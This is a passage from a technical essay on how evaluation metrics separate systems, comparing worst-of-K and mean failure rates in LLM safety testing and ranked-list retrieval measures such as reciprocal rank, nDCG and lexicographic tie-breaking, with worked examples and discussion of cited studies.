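The worst-of-K rate separates these models better as K grows to about 100. After that, both models' rates approach 100% and the gap closes. The average of the same responses separates the models better at every K above 1 and keeps improving as K grows. In this case the gain comes from the extra responses, and some of it is lost under the worst-of-K rate because that rate doesn't reflect how many of the responses were unsafe.

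A metric's sensitivity to change also depends on how a model's failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose a safeguard halves every failure probability, so D's falls from 10% to 5% on every prompt and E's falls from 60% to 30% on the fifth of prompts where it is weak. With different sets of 200 prompts before and after the safeguard, the expected improvements, measured in standard errors, are as follows.

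| Metric | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Average of ten | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Worst of ten | 5.2 | 0.1 |

E's worst-of-ten rate barely falls, from 20.0% to 19.4%, because a 30% chance of failure on each try still makes at least one failure in ten tries almost certain. That small drop is accurate if the concern is a persistent attacker, but a developer who reported only this metric might discard a safeguard that halves the harm from ordinary use.

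The worst-of-K rate changes less between redraws if the evaluator samples more than K responses. Given n responses to a prompt, of which u are unsafe, the chance that a random K of them includes an unsafe one is

1 − C(n − u, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With two unsafe responses out of 20 and K = 5, this is 45%. Five fresh responses would give only a pass or a fail.

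### Twelve reasoning models on the three metrics

Jiang and colleagues scored twelve reasoning models on 60 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, with five responses per prompt. The three safest were DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ and an early version of Google's Gemini with visible reasoning.

| Model | Safe@1 | ConsSafe@5 | Safe@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 97.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| R1 | 93.7% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
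| Gemini-Thinking | 88.0% | 91.7% | 76.7% |

R1's 19 unsafe responses were spread across 13 prompts, while QwQ's nine came from four. R1 scores higher on ConsSafe@5 because only one of its prompts had a majority of unsafe responses, compared with two of QwQ's. If each model's 60 prompts are treated as a separate sample, the gap between R1 and QwQ is about 2.4 standard errors on Safe@5 and less than 1.5 on Safe@1.

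The same method gives a rough estimate of discriminative power across all 66 pairs of models. Safe@5 separates 42 pairs (64%) and ConsSafe@5 separates 46 (70%). The published figures give only a range for Safe@1, from 45 to 50 pairs (68% to 76%).

Safe@5 separated the fewest pairs overall, even though it did best among the three safest models. The other nine models all failed at least once on more than half of the prompts. Their Safe@5 scores span only 30 points, while their Safe@1 scores span 48. ConsSafe@5 produced four exact ties, compared with one for Safe@5 and none for Safe@1.

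QwQ's clear lead over R1 didn't hold on other prompts. On 50 prompts from WildJailbreak, which contains requests reworded to get past refusals, R1 scored 56% on Safe@5 and QwQ scored 46%. The difference isn't significant, but it doesn't support the earlier ranking.

### What repeated sampling found in older models

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repeated sampling alone can raise an attack success rate. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the worst-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

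Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to produce an unsafe response, but gave others a small chance of failure where there had been practically none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average. The worst-of-49 rate still went up, because a prompt with a 2% chance of failure on each try has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 49 tries.

In a second experiment, they sent 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier study to the smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response was unsafe for 83% of the prompts, nearly as high as the 88% that the earlier study reported for its most successful attack on that model. The earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported a one-shot rate of 31%.

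Llama 2 dates from 2023, and many of the 160 prompts weren't really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83% is weak evidence of how safe current models are. But the way attempts are aggregated can affect the success rate for any model that samples its answers. For example, an older paper reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but it used 392 responses per prompt for the first attack and one for the second.

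Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model gets a one-shot rate of 1%, a worst-of-ten rate of 10% and a worst-of-100 rate of 63%. Nguyen and colleagues found that their three judges disagreed widely under repeated sampling. With one response to each of 50 plain requests, all three gave Llama 2 a failure rate of 0%. With 100 responses to each, the rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under StrongREJECT. An informal check by hand found real failures on about 42% of the requests. An evaluator should therefore check the flagged responses before reporting a worst-of-K rate.

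### Measuring consistency

Some studies measure how often a model's answer to the same prompt changes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got verdicts that varied between tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time.

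Larsen also sorted each prompt's 20 responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then scored the prompt by the share in the most common category. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the four models but refused least often, at 78.5%. Qwen3 8B refused most often, at 92.5%, and tied for least consistent. This measure can't replace a failure rate, because a model that fulfilled every harmful request would be perfectly consistent.

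The share of prompts with at least one changed answer is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time, but that about a third of the prompts they had refused succeeded at least once after small changes in wording. Repeated attempts alone could produce a share that high. A model with a 6% chance of failing on each attempt would fail at least once on 35% of prompts after seven attempts, without being especially weak on any of them.

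*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a conventional benchmark score from three responses per prompt with failure rates from 20 to 100 responses. Four models answered the same set of about 225 prompts. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and some changed rank.

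The paper gives few figures for individual models, and the scoring changed along with the number of responses. The benchmark score gives half marks for both refusals and partial compliance, so two models could get the same score with different numbers of unsafe responses. Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rate rose with more responses before levelling off. An average over independent responses should not rise systematically as more are sampled, though the share of prompts with at least one failure should. The results are a good reason to sample more responses, but they don't show how much of the reordering came from the extra sampling.

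### Estimating the rate for many attempts

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the failure rate as a curve over the number of attempts. A curve would show where D and E swap places, which a single value of K would hide. Sampling a thousand responses to every prompt is expensive, however, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose estimating the rate for N attempts from a smaller number, n:

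worst-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − worst-of-n rate) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly the remaining prompts start to fail as attempts increase. The evaluator finds it by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, to the failure counts for each prompt. If two models both have a worst-of-100 rate of 60%, but α is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second, their estimated worst-of-1,000 rates are 84% and 75%.

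With 100 responses per prompt, the method predicted the rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found a reversal between two attacks, rather than between two models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than the other after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

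The beta distribution gives every prompt a nonzero chance of failure, so the estimated rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. For a model like E, which never fails on most prompts, the estimate would keep rising after the true rate had leveled off at 20%.

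## Why do some measures of ranked lists separate systems better than others?

A search engine returns its results in order, and measures of search quality differ in how much of that order they use. Reciprocal rank uses only one result:

reciprocal rank = 1 / position of the first relevant result

It is 1 if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result comes second, and 0 if the list has none. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) uses every result down to a chosen depth:

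DCG = sum over positions of gain / log₂(position + 1)

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) scores a ranked list by adding up the gain from each result, with less weight for lower ranks. A result's gain is its relevance, often graded from 0 to 3. The first result keeps its full gain, and the third keeps half of its gain. Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides the total by the highest possible DCG, so a perfect list scores 1.

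Suppose three documents are relevant to a query, with grades of 3, 2 and 1, and all others have a grade of 0. Systems S and T each return five results.

| System | Grades in order | Reciprocal rank | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0, 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 3.28 | 0.69 |
| T | 0, 1, 0, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.56 |

The DCG of S is 3/log₂3 + 2/log₂4 + 1/log₂6, or 1.89 + 1 + 0.39 = 3.28. The best order has a DCG of 4.76. The two systems tie on reciprocal rank, although S puts the most relevant document second and T puts the least relevant of the three there. If the assessors had marked documents only as relevant or irrelevant, nDCG would be 0.71 for S and 0.68 for T. Most of the gap in nDCG therefore comes from the grades, and the rest from the positions.

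### More possible scores, fewer ties

A measure that uses more positions and more grades can produce more distinct scores, so two systems tie less often. The next table shows this for lists of five results with the three relevant documents placed at random.

| Measure | Possible scores | Chance that two random lists tie |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 3 | 46% |
| nDCG, relevant or irrelevant | 10 | 10% |
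| nDCG, three different grades | 60 | 1.7% |

When two systems tie on a query, that query gives a significance test no reason to prefer either one.

Good systems tie most often on reciprocal rank. In this example, a list with a relevant result in first place has a 60% chance of tying with a random list, compared with 10% for a list whose first relevant result comes third. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) shows that this effect grows with the number of relevant documents, and that real systems tie at the top even more often than the calculation predicts. In one set of document searches from 2021, two systems' lists for the same query tied on reciprocal rank 81% of the time.

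### Changing how a measure combines results

Webber and colleagues found that reading further down the list mattered more than the choice of measure. In *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, Chen and Sakai (2023) varied how a measure combines the results. They split each measure into a reading model, which gives the chance that a user continues from each result to the next, and a rule that turns the results read into one value. For each of six reading models, they tried up to seven rules, using one collection of 80 queries and 39 systems and another of 43 queries and 38 systems.

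Two of the rules show the effect of using more information. The expected rate of gain adds up the relevance of everything the user reads and divides it by the expected number of results read, while the maximum relevance counts only the best result read. Chen and Sakai measured consistency by randomly splitting the queries in half 1,000 times. The table gives the average tau for five of the reading models. In expected reciprocal rank, the user is more likely to stop after a more relevant result.

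| Reading model | Rate of gain, 80 queries | Maximum, 80 queries | Rate of gain, 43 queries | Maximum, 43 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.755 | 0.600 | 0.643 | 0.490 |
| DCG at 10 | 0.763 | 0.687 | 0.644 | 0.614 |
| Rank-biased precision | 0.762 | 0.681 | 0.674 | 0.639 |
| Average precision | 0.753 | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.723 | 0.619 | 0.573 | 0.448 |

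The rate of gain was more consistent in every row. It also did well on discriminative power under Tukey's test, while the maximum came last with four of the six reading models. Chen and Sakai suggest that the maximum did poorly because later results can't change it once the user has read the best one, so many systems get similar scores.

Using more results wasn't always better. On the smaller collection, a rule that averages the best result and the last one read was slightly more consistent than the rate of gain with the DCG reading model (0.651). But a rule that counts only the last result read did very badly with precision at 10, where it scores a system on its tenth result alone (tau of 0.276 on the smaller collection).

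Changing the rule can also change which systems rank highest. With the precision reading model, whenever two rules gave different rankings, the tau between those rankings was 0.90 or lower. A new rule may therefore separate systems better but measure something slightly different. Chen and Sakai recommend changing only one standard measure, expected reciprocal rank. Replacing its usual rule with the rate of gain increased its discriminative power and left the systems in much the same order.

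### When nDCG ties too

nDCG loses its advantage when a query has only one relevant document. The score is then 1/log₂(position + 1), or 0 if the document isn't in the top ten. That allows only eleven scores, the same number as reciprocal rank with the same cut-off, and the two measures always agree on which list is better.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) counted how often nDCG over the top ten results fails to separate 14 rerankers, which are models that reorder search results. They counted a query as a failure if all 14 scored 1, all 14 scored 0, or at least half of the 91 pairs of rerankers tied.

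| Benchmark | Relevance labels | Queries | Share with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR | Relevant or not | 649 | 45.6% |
| BRIGHT | Relevant or not | 1,366 | 30.7% |
| ViDoRe v3 | Three-point scale | 2,419 | 23.1% |
| TREC-DL 2019 | 0 to 3 | 43 | 7.0% |
| TREC-DL 2020 | 0 to 3 | 54 | 5.6% |

Each TREC-DL figure represents three queries, so it is imprecise, but the difference from NanoBEIR is far too large to be due to chance. Grades probably explain only part of the difference, since ViDoRe v3 also has grades and its failure rate is closer to BRIGHT's. TREC-DL also has many relevant passages per query, about 95 in 2019 and 67 in 2020 by Diaz's count, which makes it hard for 14 rerankers to produce equally good top-ten lists.

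Schmidt and colleagues then kept the nDCG formula but replaced the labels. A language model compared each query's documents with one another and checked each document against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it directly answers the question. A statistical model used the results to give each document a gain between 0 and 1. On NanoBEIR, the share of reranker pairs with a significant difference rose from 34.1% to 63.5%.

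A simpler version sets the gain to the share of criteria that a document meets. It separated about as many pairs of systems, even though it left more documents tied. Most of the improvement in separation therefore came from having several levels of relevance for every document, and breaking the remaining ties added little.

Schmidt and colleagues also asked 46 paid annotators to grade the rerankers' top five results without knowing which system had produced them. In 185 comparisons, only one of the two versions of nDCG agreed with most of the annotators. The version with the new labels was the one that agreed in 72.4% of these comparisons, compared with about 53% expected by chance. But when the new scores differed by less than 0.02, the annotators preferred the higher-scoring list only 47.2% of the time, so the researchers treat such small gaps as ties.

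The new labels warrant caution. The annotators' questions resembled the five criteria, and the researchers work for Cohere, which sells two of the rerankers. The new labels also moved one reranker, zerank-2, from last place to first on NanoBEIR. Its developer had trained it on language models' preferences, which might resemble those of the model that produced the labels. But the human annotators also tended to favour zerank rerankers when the two versions of nDCG disagreed, so shared preferences are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

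### Breaking ties one result at a time

Better labels cost money. An evaluator who wants to keep reciprocal rank's verdicts can instead break its ties with information already in the lists. Diaz's method, lexicographic precision, does this in the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match:

1. List the positions of the relevant results in each system's ranking, from the top down.
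2. Compare the first position in each list. If they differ, prefer the system with the smaller number, as reciprocal rank would.
3. If they match, compare the second positions, then the third, and stop at the first difference.
4. If every position matches, record no preference.

The relevant results are at positions 2, 3 and 5 for S and at 2, 4 and 5 for T. The first relevant result is at position 2 for both, so we compare the second, and S wins because 3 is less than 4.

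Users differ in how many relevant results they need. Reciprocal rank measures how well a system serves the user who is easiest to satisfy, who needs only one. If two systems serve that user equally well, the method compares them on a user who needs two, then on one who needs three.

To compare systems over many queries, the evaluator has to give each preference a size, and Diaz offers two ways to do this. The first subtracts the reciprocals of the two positions that decided the comparison, so S beats T by 1/3 − 1/4, or 0.083. When the first relevant results are at different positions, this equals the difference in reciprocal rank. The second counts every preference as 1.

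These two versions can disagree about which system is better. Suppose one system wins by 0.5 on one query and loses by 0.01 on each of two others. It wins by an average of 0.16 under the reciprocal version but loses two queries to one under the equal version. The reciprocal version mostly follows reciprocal rank, because differences further down the list are small. The equal version counts a win at position 50 as much as a win at position 1.

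### What fewer ties achieved

Diaz tested the method on 18 sets of search and recommendation results. The table shows five of them, with the share of system pairs that each measure separated under Tukey's test.

| Data | Queries or users | Ties, reciprocal rank | Ties, lexicographic | Pairs separated, reciprocal rank | Reciprocal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News search, 2004 | 249 | 44.2% | 0.4% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 27.3% |
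| Web search, 2014 | 50 | 41.9% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Passage search, 2020 | 54 | 50.3% | 2.6% | 28.4% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| Document search, 2021 | 57 | 80.8% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| Beer recommendations | 17,564 | 45.7% | 41.7% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 96.2% |

The method removed nearly all the ties in the search data, but discriminative power rose much less. In the 2021 document searches, ties fell from 81% to almost none, but the reciprocal version still separated only 6.4% of system pairs. Reciprocal rank tied on nearly half of the beer recommendations yet separated 91% of system pairs, probably because there were more than 17,000 users.

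Under Tukey's test, the reciprocal version separated more pairs than reciprocal rank on 15 of the 18 data sets, the same number on one, and fewer on two. The equal version separated fewer on six, including five of the six web collections, possibly because it discards the size of large wins. The reciprocal version is therefore the safer replacement, though its gains are often small. These results are more mixed than Diaz's claim that both versions outperform reciprocal rank, often by a very large margin.

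The tie-breaks seem to measure something close to what reciprocal rank measures. Diaz hid the first relevant result in each list and used the remaining relevant results to predict which list reciprocal rank would prefer. The predictions were right 84% to 93% of the time on the search data, but only 59% to 79% of the time on the recommendation data, where the lists contained few relevant items.

Diaz also removed queries or relevance labels at random and checked whether each method still preferred the same systems as reciprocal rank did on the full data. On the reduced data, the reciprocal version agreed with those preferences at least as often as reciprocal rank itself did. The equal version agreed less often, as expected, because it ignores the size of each win.

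### Starting from the worst-placed result

Some users, such as lawyers searching company records or examiners checking patents, need every relevant document because the one they miss could be the one that matters. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) proposes lexicographic recall for this case. It compares the position of the lowest-ranked relevant document in each system's list, and the system that places its document higher is rated better. If the positions match, it compares the next-lowest relevant documents, and so on up the list.

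Tie-breaking matters because most systems return only part of a collection. Diaz and colleagues place any relevant document that a system didn't return at the bottom of the collection. Two systems that each miss at least one relevant document therefore tie on the lowest position, even if one misses a single document and the other misses ten. The method breaks the tie by comparing the positions of relevant documents further up the list. Diaz and colleagues report that it has much higher discriminative power than existing recall measures and is more stable when relevance labels are missing.

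The two lexicographic methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system places three relevant documents at positions 1, 50 and 51, and another places them at 2, 3 and 4. Lexicographic precision ranks the first system higher, and lexicographic recall ranks the second higher. nDCG, which gives some weight to every position, also ranks the second higher, with scores of 0.73 and 0.63.

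### What the tie-breaking costs

In that example, nothing after the first difference affects the result, which is the main drawback of a lexicographic rule. Lexicographic precision ranks the first system higher because its first relevant document appears one place earlier, and it would still do so if that system's other two relevant documents moved from positions 50 and 51 to 5,000 and 5,001. The form that Diaz tested also does not account for relevance grades, so it would rank S above T even if T's first relevant document were perfect and S's barely useful.

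The other drawback is that no system gets a score of its own. Lexicographic precision only compares two rankings or two systems, so Diaz doesn't call it a metric. An evaluator can't use it to publish one number for a system or set a minimum standard, and needs the old systems' original lists to compare a new system with them.

The preferences may not produce a ranking. Suppose three systems finish in the order F, G, H on one query, G, H, F on a second, and H, F, G on a third. If every preference counts as 1, F beats G on two queries, G beats H on two, and H beats F on two. Average scores can't produce such a cycle. The evaluator could score each system by its average margin against the others, but that score would depend on which other systems were included.

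### Unsafe items in a recommendation list

Most language model safety tests produce no ranked list, but tests of recommendation are an exception. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that recommend films and games to people with particular sensitivities, such as a fear of needles or a history of self-harm. The researchers use parental guides and a database of content warnings to calculate each film's risk for each of 20 sensitivities, and count a recommendation as a violation if the risk is at least 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

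The safety violation ratio is the share of recommended items that are violations. The second measure, sensitivity DCG, applies the DCG formula with a gain of 1 for each violation and 0 for everything else:

S-DCG = sum over positions of violation / log₂(position + 1)

S-DCG gives more weight to violations near the top of a list, on the assumption that people are more likely to notice and choose items there. A higher value is worse. If one film in a list of five is a violation, the ratio of violations to items is 0.2 wherever that film appears, but S-DCG is 1 if it comes first and 0.39 if it comes last. For a five-item list, the ratio has six possible values and S-DCG has 32, so S-DCG should produce fewer ties.

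The positions of violations added little information about the nine existing systems that Hao and colleagues tested on films. If a system's violations are spread evenly over the five positions, its average S-DCG is its violation ratio times 2.95, the sum of the five discounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a ratio of 0.351, so its S-DCG should be 1.03, which matches the reported figure. All nine systems were within 6% of this prediction. S-DCG can separate systems better than the plain ratio only if they differ in where they put unsafe items, and these nine differed little.

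The largest departure from the prediction reversed the order of two systems. Google's Gemma3-27B had a violation ratio of 0.355, which was 0.4 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its S-DCG was lower, at 0.99, because fewer of its violations were near the top of its lists. With 1,212 test conversations and five films in each list, the standard error of that difference in the ratio would be about 0.9 points if all the verdicts were independent, so the data don't show which system recommends fewer unsafe films.

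A low violation score, like a low failure rate on harmful prompts, does not necessarily mean that a system is safe. On games, Gemma3-27B had a violation ratio of only 0.0018, but it found less than 1% of the games that people had recommended. Hao and colleagues warn that some systems get low violation scores because they rarely recommend games in the catalogue, and only those games can count as violations. Both safety measures should therefore be read alongside a measure of recommendation quality.

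Weighting violations by position does least to separate systems that are already safe. Hao and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to avoid unsafe recommendations, and its violation ratio on films was 0.0122, or about six violations per 100 lists. At least 94 of every 100 lists therefore contain no violations and score 0 on both measures. Two systems this safe would tie on most conversations, no matter how S-DCG discounted the positions.

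## Can measures of ranked lists be used where there is no ranked list?

A chatbot that recommends five films puts them in an order, so a measure such as S-DCG can give the lower-ranked films less weight. Five answers to one harmful request have no such order. An evaluator who wants to apply reciprocal rank or nDCG to them needs an order, which could be a real one, as with the turns of a conversation, the order in which the evaluator happened to sample the responses, or a ranking from most to least harmful.

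### Conversations and successive attempts

The turns of a conversation have an order, so reciprocal rank can measure how early the first unsafe reply comes. A model scores 0.5 if that reply comes on turn 2 and 0.125 if it comes on turn 8. Conversations with no unsafe reply score 0, whereas the average number of turns before a failure would be undefined for them.

It is harder to decide how much more an early failure should count than a late one. Reciprocal rank makes a failure on turn 2 four times as bad as one on turn 8, and the DCG discount makes it twice as bad. Neither ratio was chosen with conversations in mind. If 70% of users continue after each turn, 70% reach turn 2 and about 8% reach turn 8, so the early failure affects more than eight times as many people. The two failures are almost equally useful to an attacker who is willing to continue for twenty turns.

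Successive attempts also have a real order if the attacker rewrites each request in response to the last refusal. The position of the first success then measures how much work the attacker had to do. But models that behave very differently can have the same average reciprocal rank. A model that complies on the first attempt for half of the requests and never for the rest scores 0.5, the same as a model that always complies on the second attempt.

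In search, nDCG's discount for lower positions can be a poor fit when a language model reads the results. Many language models now answer questions from passages found by a search engine, and developers often score those passages with nDCG. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, moved one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones and asked a small Qwen model 500 questions. nDCG fell steadily as the passage moved down, but the model's accuracy was highest when the passage was near either end of the list and lowest when it was in the middle.

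nDCG also gives every irrelevant passage a gain of zero, however misleading it is. With one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, six models were 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate when the irrelevant passages were strongly distracting than when they were weakly so. Trappolini and colleagues therefore score each passage by the chance that a model given only that passage will attempt an answer. The score is positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it isn't. One version of their measure learns a weight for each position, and a simpler version drops position altogether. They report a correlation with answer accuracy up to 36% higher than that of traditional measures.

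The same caution applies to S-DCG, which assumes that people notice the top of a list first. If a shopping agent rather than a person reads the recommendations, an evaluator would have to check which positions influence the agent before choosing a discount.

### Responses sampled independently

Suppose an evaluator samples five responses to a prompt from each of two models and numbers them as they arrive. One model fails only on the first response, and the other fails on every response except the first. The reciprocal ranks of their first failures are 1 and 0.5, so the model with one failure looks twice as bad as the model with four. The responses could have arrived in any order, so this result is due to chance.

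Averaging over every possible order removes the accident, and the score then depends only on how many responses were unsafe.

| Unsafe responses out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank, averaged over all orders | 0 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Worst of five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged reciprocal rank lies between two familiar metrics. It gives the first failure on a prompt more weight than the others, but it contains no new information about the model.

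DCG averaged over all orders is proportional to the number of unsafe responses, so it ranks models exactly as the failure rate does. Skipping the averaging only adds noise. With five responses, the discount raises the within-prompt variance by 14%, which is like sampling about 4.4 responses instead of five.

### Sorting the responses by harm

If a judge has graded the responses, the evaluator can sort them from most to least harmful and give more weight to the top of the list. nDCG itself cannot separate models here, because a sorted list is already in the best possible order. Harm scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0 give an nDCG of 1, and so do scores of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If every response is harmless, nDCG is undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero.

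Dividing by a fixed maximum, instead of by the list's own best total, solves this. The natural choice is the total that K responses of maximum harm would get, which for K = 4 is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56. The result is a weighted average of the sorted harm scores:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_K h_K

where h₁ is the highest harm score, h₂ the next highest, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. The score for a model is the average over its prompts.

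In a hypothetical comparison, models L and M each give four responses to each of two prompts, and each response gets a yes-or-no verdict. L fails twice on each prompt. M fails all four times on one prompt and never on the other.

| Weights, from most to least harmful | Meaning | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Worst of four | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | Worst of two, chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.50 |
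| 0.39, 0.25, 0.20, 0.17 | DCG discount | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The DCG discount separates two models that have the same mean by penalising L because its failures are spread over more prompts. Whether the penalty is appropriate depends on how people will use the model, as it does with a worst-of-K rate.

The discount has no particular claim to be the right compromise. In search it represents a reader who loses patience, but nobody reads through a model's responses from the most harmful down. An evaluator can derive the weights from a number of attempts instead. Suppose an attacker makes m attempts and keeps the most harmful result. If the attempts are a random m of the K sampled responses, the expected harm is a sorted average with weights

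wᵢ = C(K − i, m − 1) / C(K, m)

because response i is the worst of the m only if the other m − 1 are all less harmful. Setting m to 1 gives the mean, and setting it to K gives the worst of K. The second row of the table has m = 2. Unlike the DCG discount, these weights have a plain meaning that a reader can accept or reject.

A compromise between two metrics can also separate models worse than either metric. Model D fails 10% of the time on every prompt, while model E fails 60% of the time on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. With five responses to each of 200 prompts, they compare as follows.

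| Rule | D | E | Gap in standard errors | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 12% | 1.0 | D |
| DCG discount | 15.8% | 14.1% | 0.7 | E |
| Worst of five | 41% | 20% | 4.7 | E |

The mean and the worst-of-five rate disagree about which model is safer, so a score between them comes close to a tie.

The judge's false alarms also raise the DCG-discounted score more than they raise the mean, as happens with a worst-of-K rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model scores 1% on the mean, 1.7% with the DCG discount and 4.9% on the worst of five.

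### Averaging the worst prompts

An evaluator can sort prompts instead of responses. Each prompt gets one harm score, and the model's score is a tail average, meaning the average over the worst 5% (or some other share) of prompts. Financial analysts use the same calculation to describe losses in the worst cases, under names such as tail value at risk and conditional value at risk.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It compares two models' tail averages at every cut-off, from the worst outputs alone to all outputs, which avoids choosing a single cut-off. A model that does at least as well as its rival at every cut-off has second-order stochastic dominance over it.

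Suppose one model's harm scores on four prompts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and another's are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Comparing the scores place by place doesn't show which model is safer, because the first model has a lower worst score but a higher second-worst score. Tail averages do favor the first model, since its average is lower whether we take the worst one, two, three or four scores.

| Prompts averaged | First model | Second model |
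|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Worst two | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Worst three | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| All four | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The first model is safer in every row, so anyone who thinks each step up the harm scale matters at least as much as the one before must prefer it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of the steps, so it is useful when the spacing of the grades is uncertain.

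Real data rarely give such a clear result at every cut-off, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how much each model violates dominance over the others. They estimate the noise with a bootstrap, test every pair of models, correcting for the number of pairs, and combine the results into a ranking.

When 12 models were compared on following general instructions, this ranking changed less with sample size than one based on average win rates. It also placed Flan-T5, an older model with a long tail of poor answers, close to last, while the win rate placed it sixth. But a win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another, so improving on it doesn't prove that a tail average is better than a plain mean. Comparing the distributions place by place also put Flan-T5 near the bottom.

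In their test of toxic language, focusing on the tail hardly mattered. The researchers collected 200,000 completions from each of five models, and place-by-place comparison and tail averages gave the same overall ranking. Judging the prompt and completion together, instead of the completion alone, moved Falcon 40B from fourth place to second.

A later study, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), gives a better idea of how well tail averages separate models. It scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using three language models as judges. For each prompt, it combined scores for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability into one harm score H, then converted H to −ln(1 − H), called log-risk. Its main metric is the average log-risk over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

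A paired bootstrap found significant differences on this metric for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. A Wilcoxon test, which compares two models' log-risk prompt by prompt, found significant differences for 48 pairs, even after Holm's correction. The two tests measure different things, but the published 95% intervals allow a rough comparison between the tail average and the mean. The two models' intervals don't overlap for 44 pairs on the mean and 41 on the tail average.

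Abhishek and colleagues argue that the models differ much more in the tail than on average. The gaps in the tail are larger in points, but the estimates are also noisier. For the model with the highest risk, the interval runs about 7% either side of the mean and about 20% either side of the tail average. The ratio of the highest value to the lowest is also smaller in the tail, at five for the tail average compared with nearly 14 for the mean.

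The two metrics also rank the models almost identically (tau = 0.96). Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. The paper instead gives gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek as its example of a reversal, but they rank seventh and eighth on both metrics, and their tail averages do not differ significantly.

Averaging the worst 10% or 2.5% of prompts, instead of the worst 5%, swaps only one pair in the ranking each time. But the study sampled one response per prompt, so we can't tell from it how much the tail would change with new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest risk on both metrics, was also one of the judges.

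The conversion to log-risk matters because harm scores bunch together in the tail. Before conversion, the tail averages of most models were above 0.96 on a scale that ends at 1. The logarithm spreads them out but adds no information. It makes a harm score of 0.998 count as about twice as bad as one of 0.96, and a judge may not be able to distinguish harm that finely.

With yes-or-no verdicts, a tail average over the worst 5% of prompts is almost worthless for separating models because scores bunch at 1. If a model fails on more than 5% of prompts, all of the worst 5% are failures and its score is 1. Of the six hypothetical models with failure rates from 4% to 24%, the safest has a true tail average of 0.8 and the other five all have 1. When the failure rate is below 5%, the score is just that rate multiplied by 20.

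*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures the tail more simply. For 700 harmful prompts, it reports the share whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.4 and several percentiles of that probability, up to the 99th. These figures show whether a safeguard changed typical responses or only the worst ones. But the 99th percentile of 700 scores depends on roughly the seventh-highest score and does not reflect how harmful the few responses above it are.

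### Comparing the worst prompts one at a time

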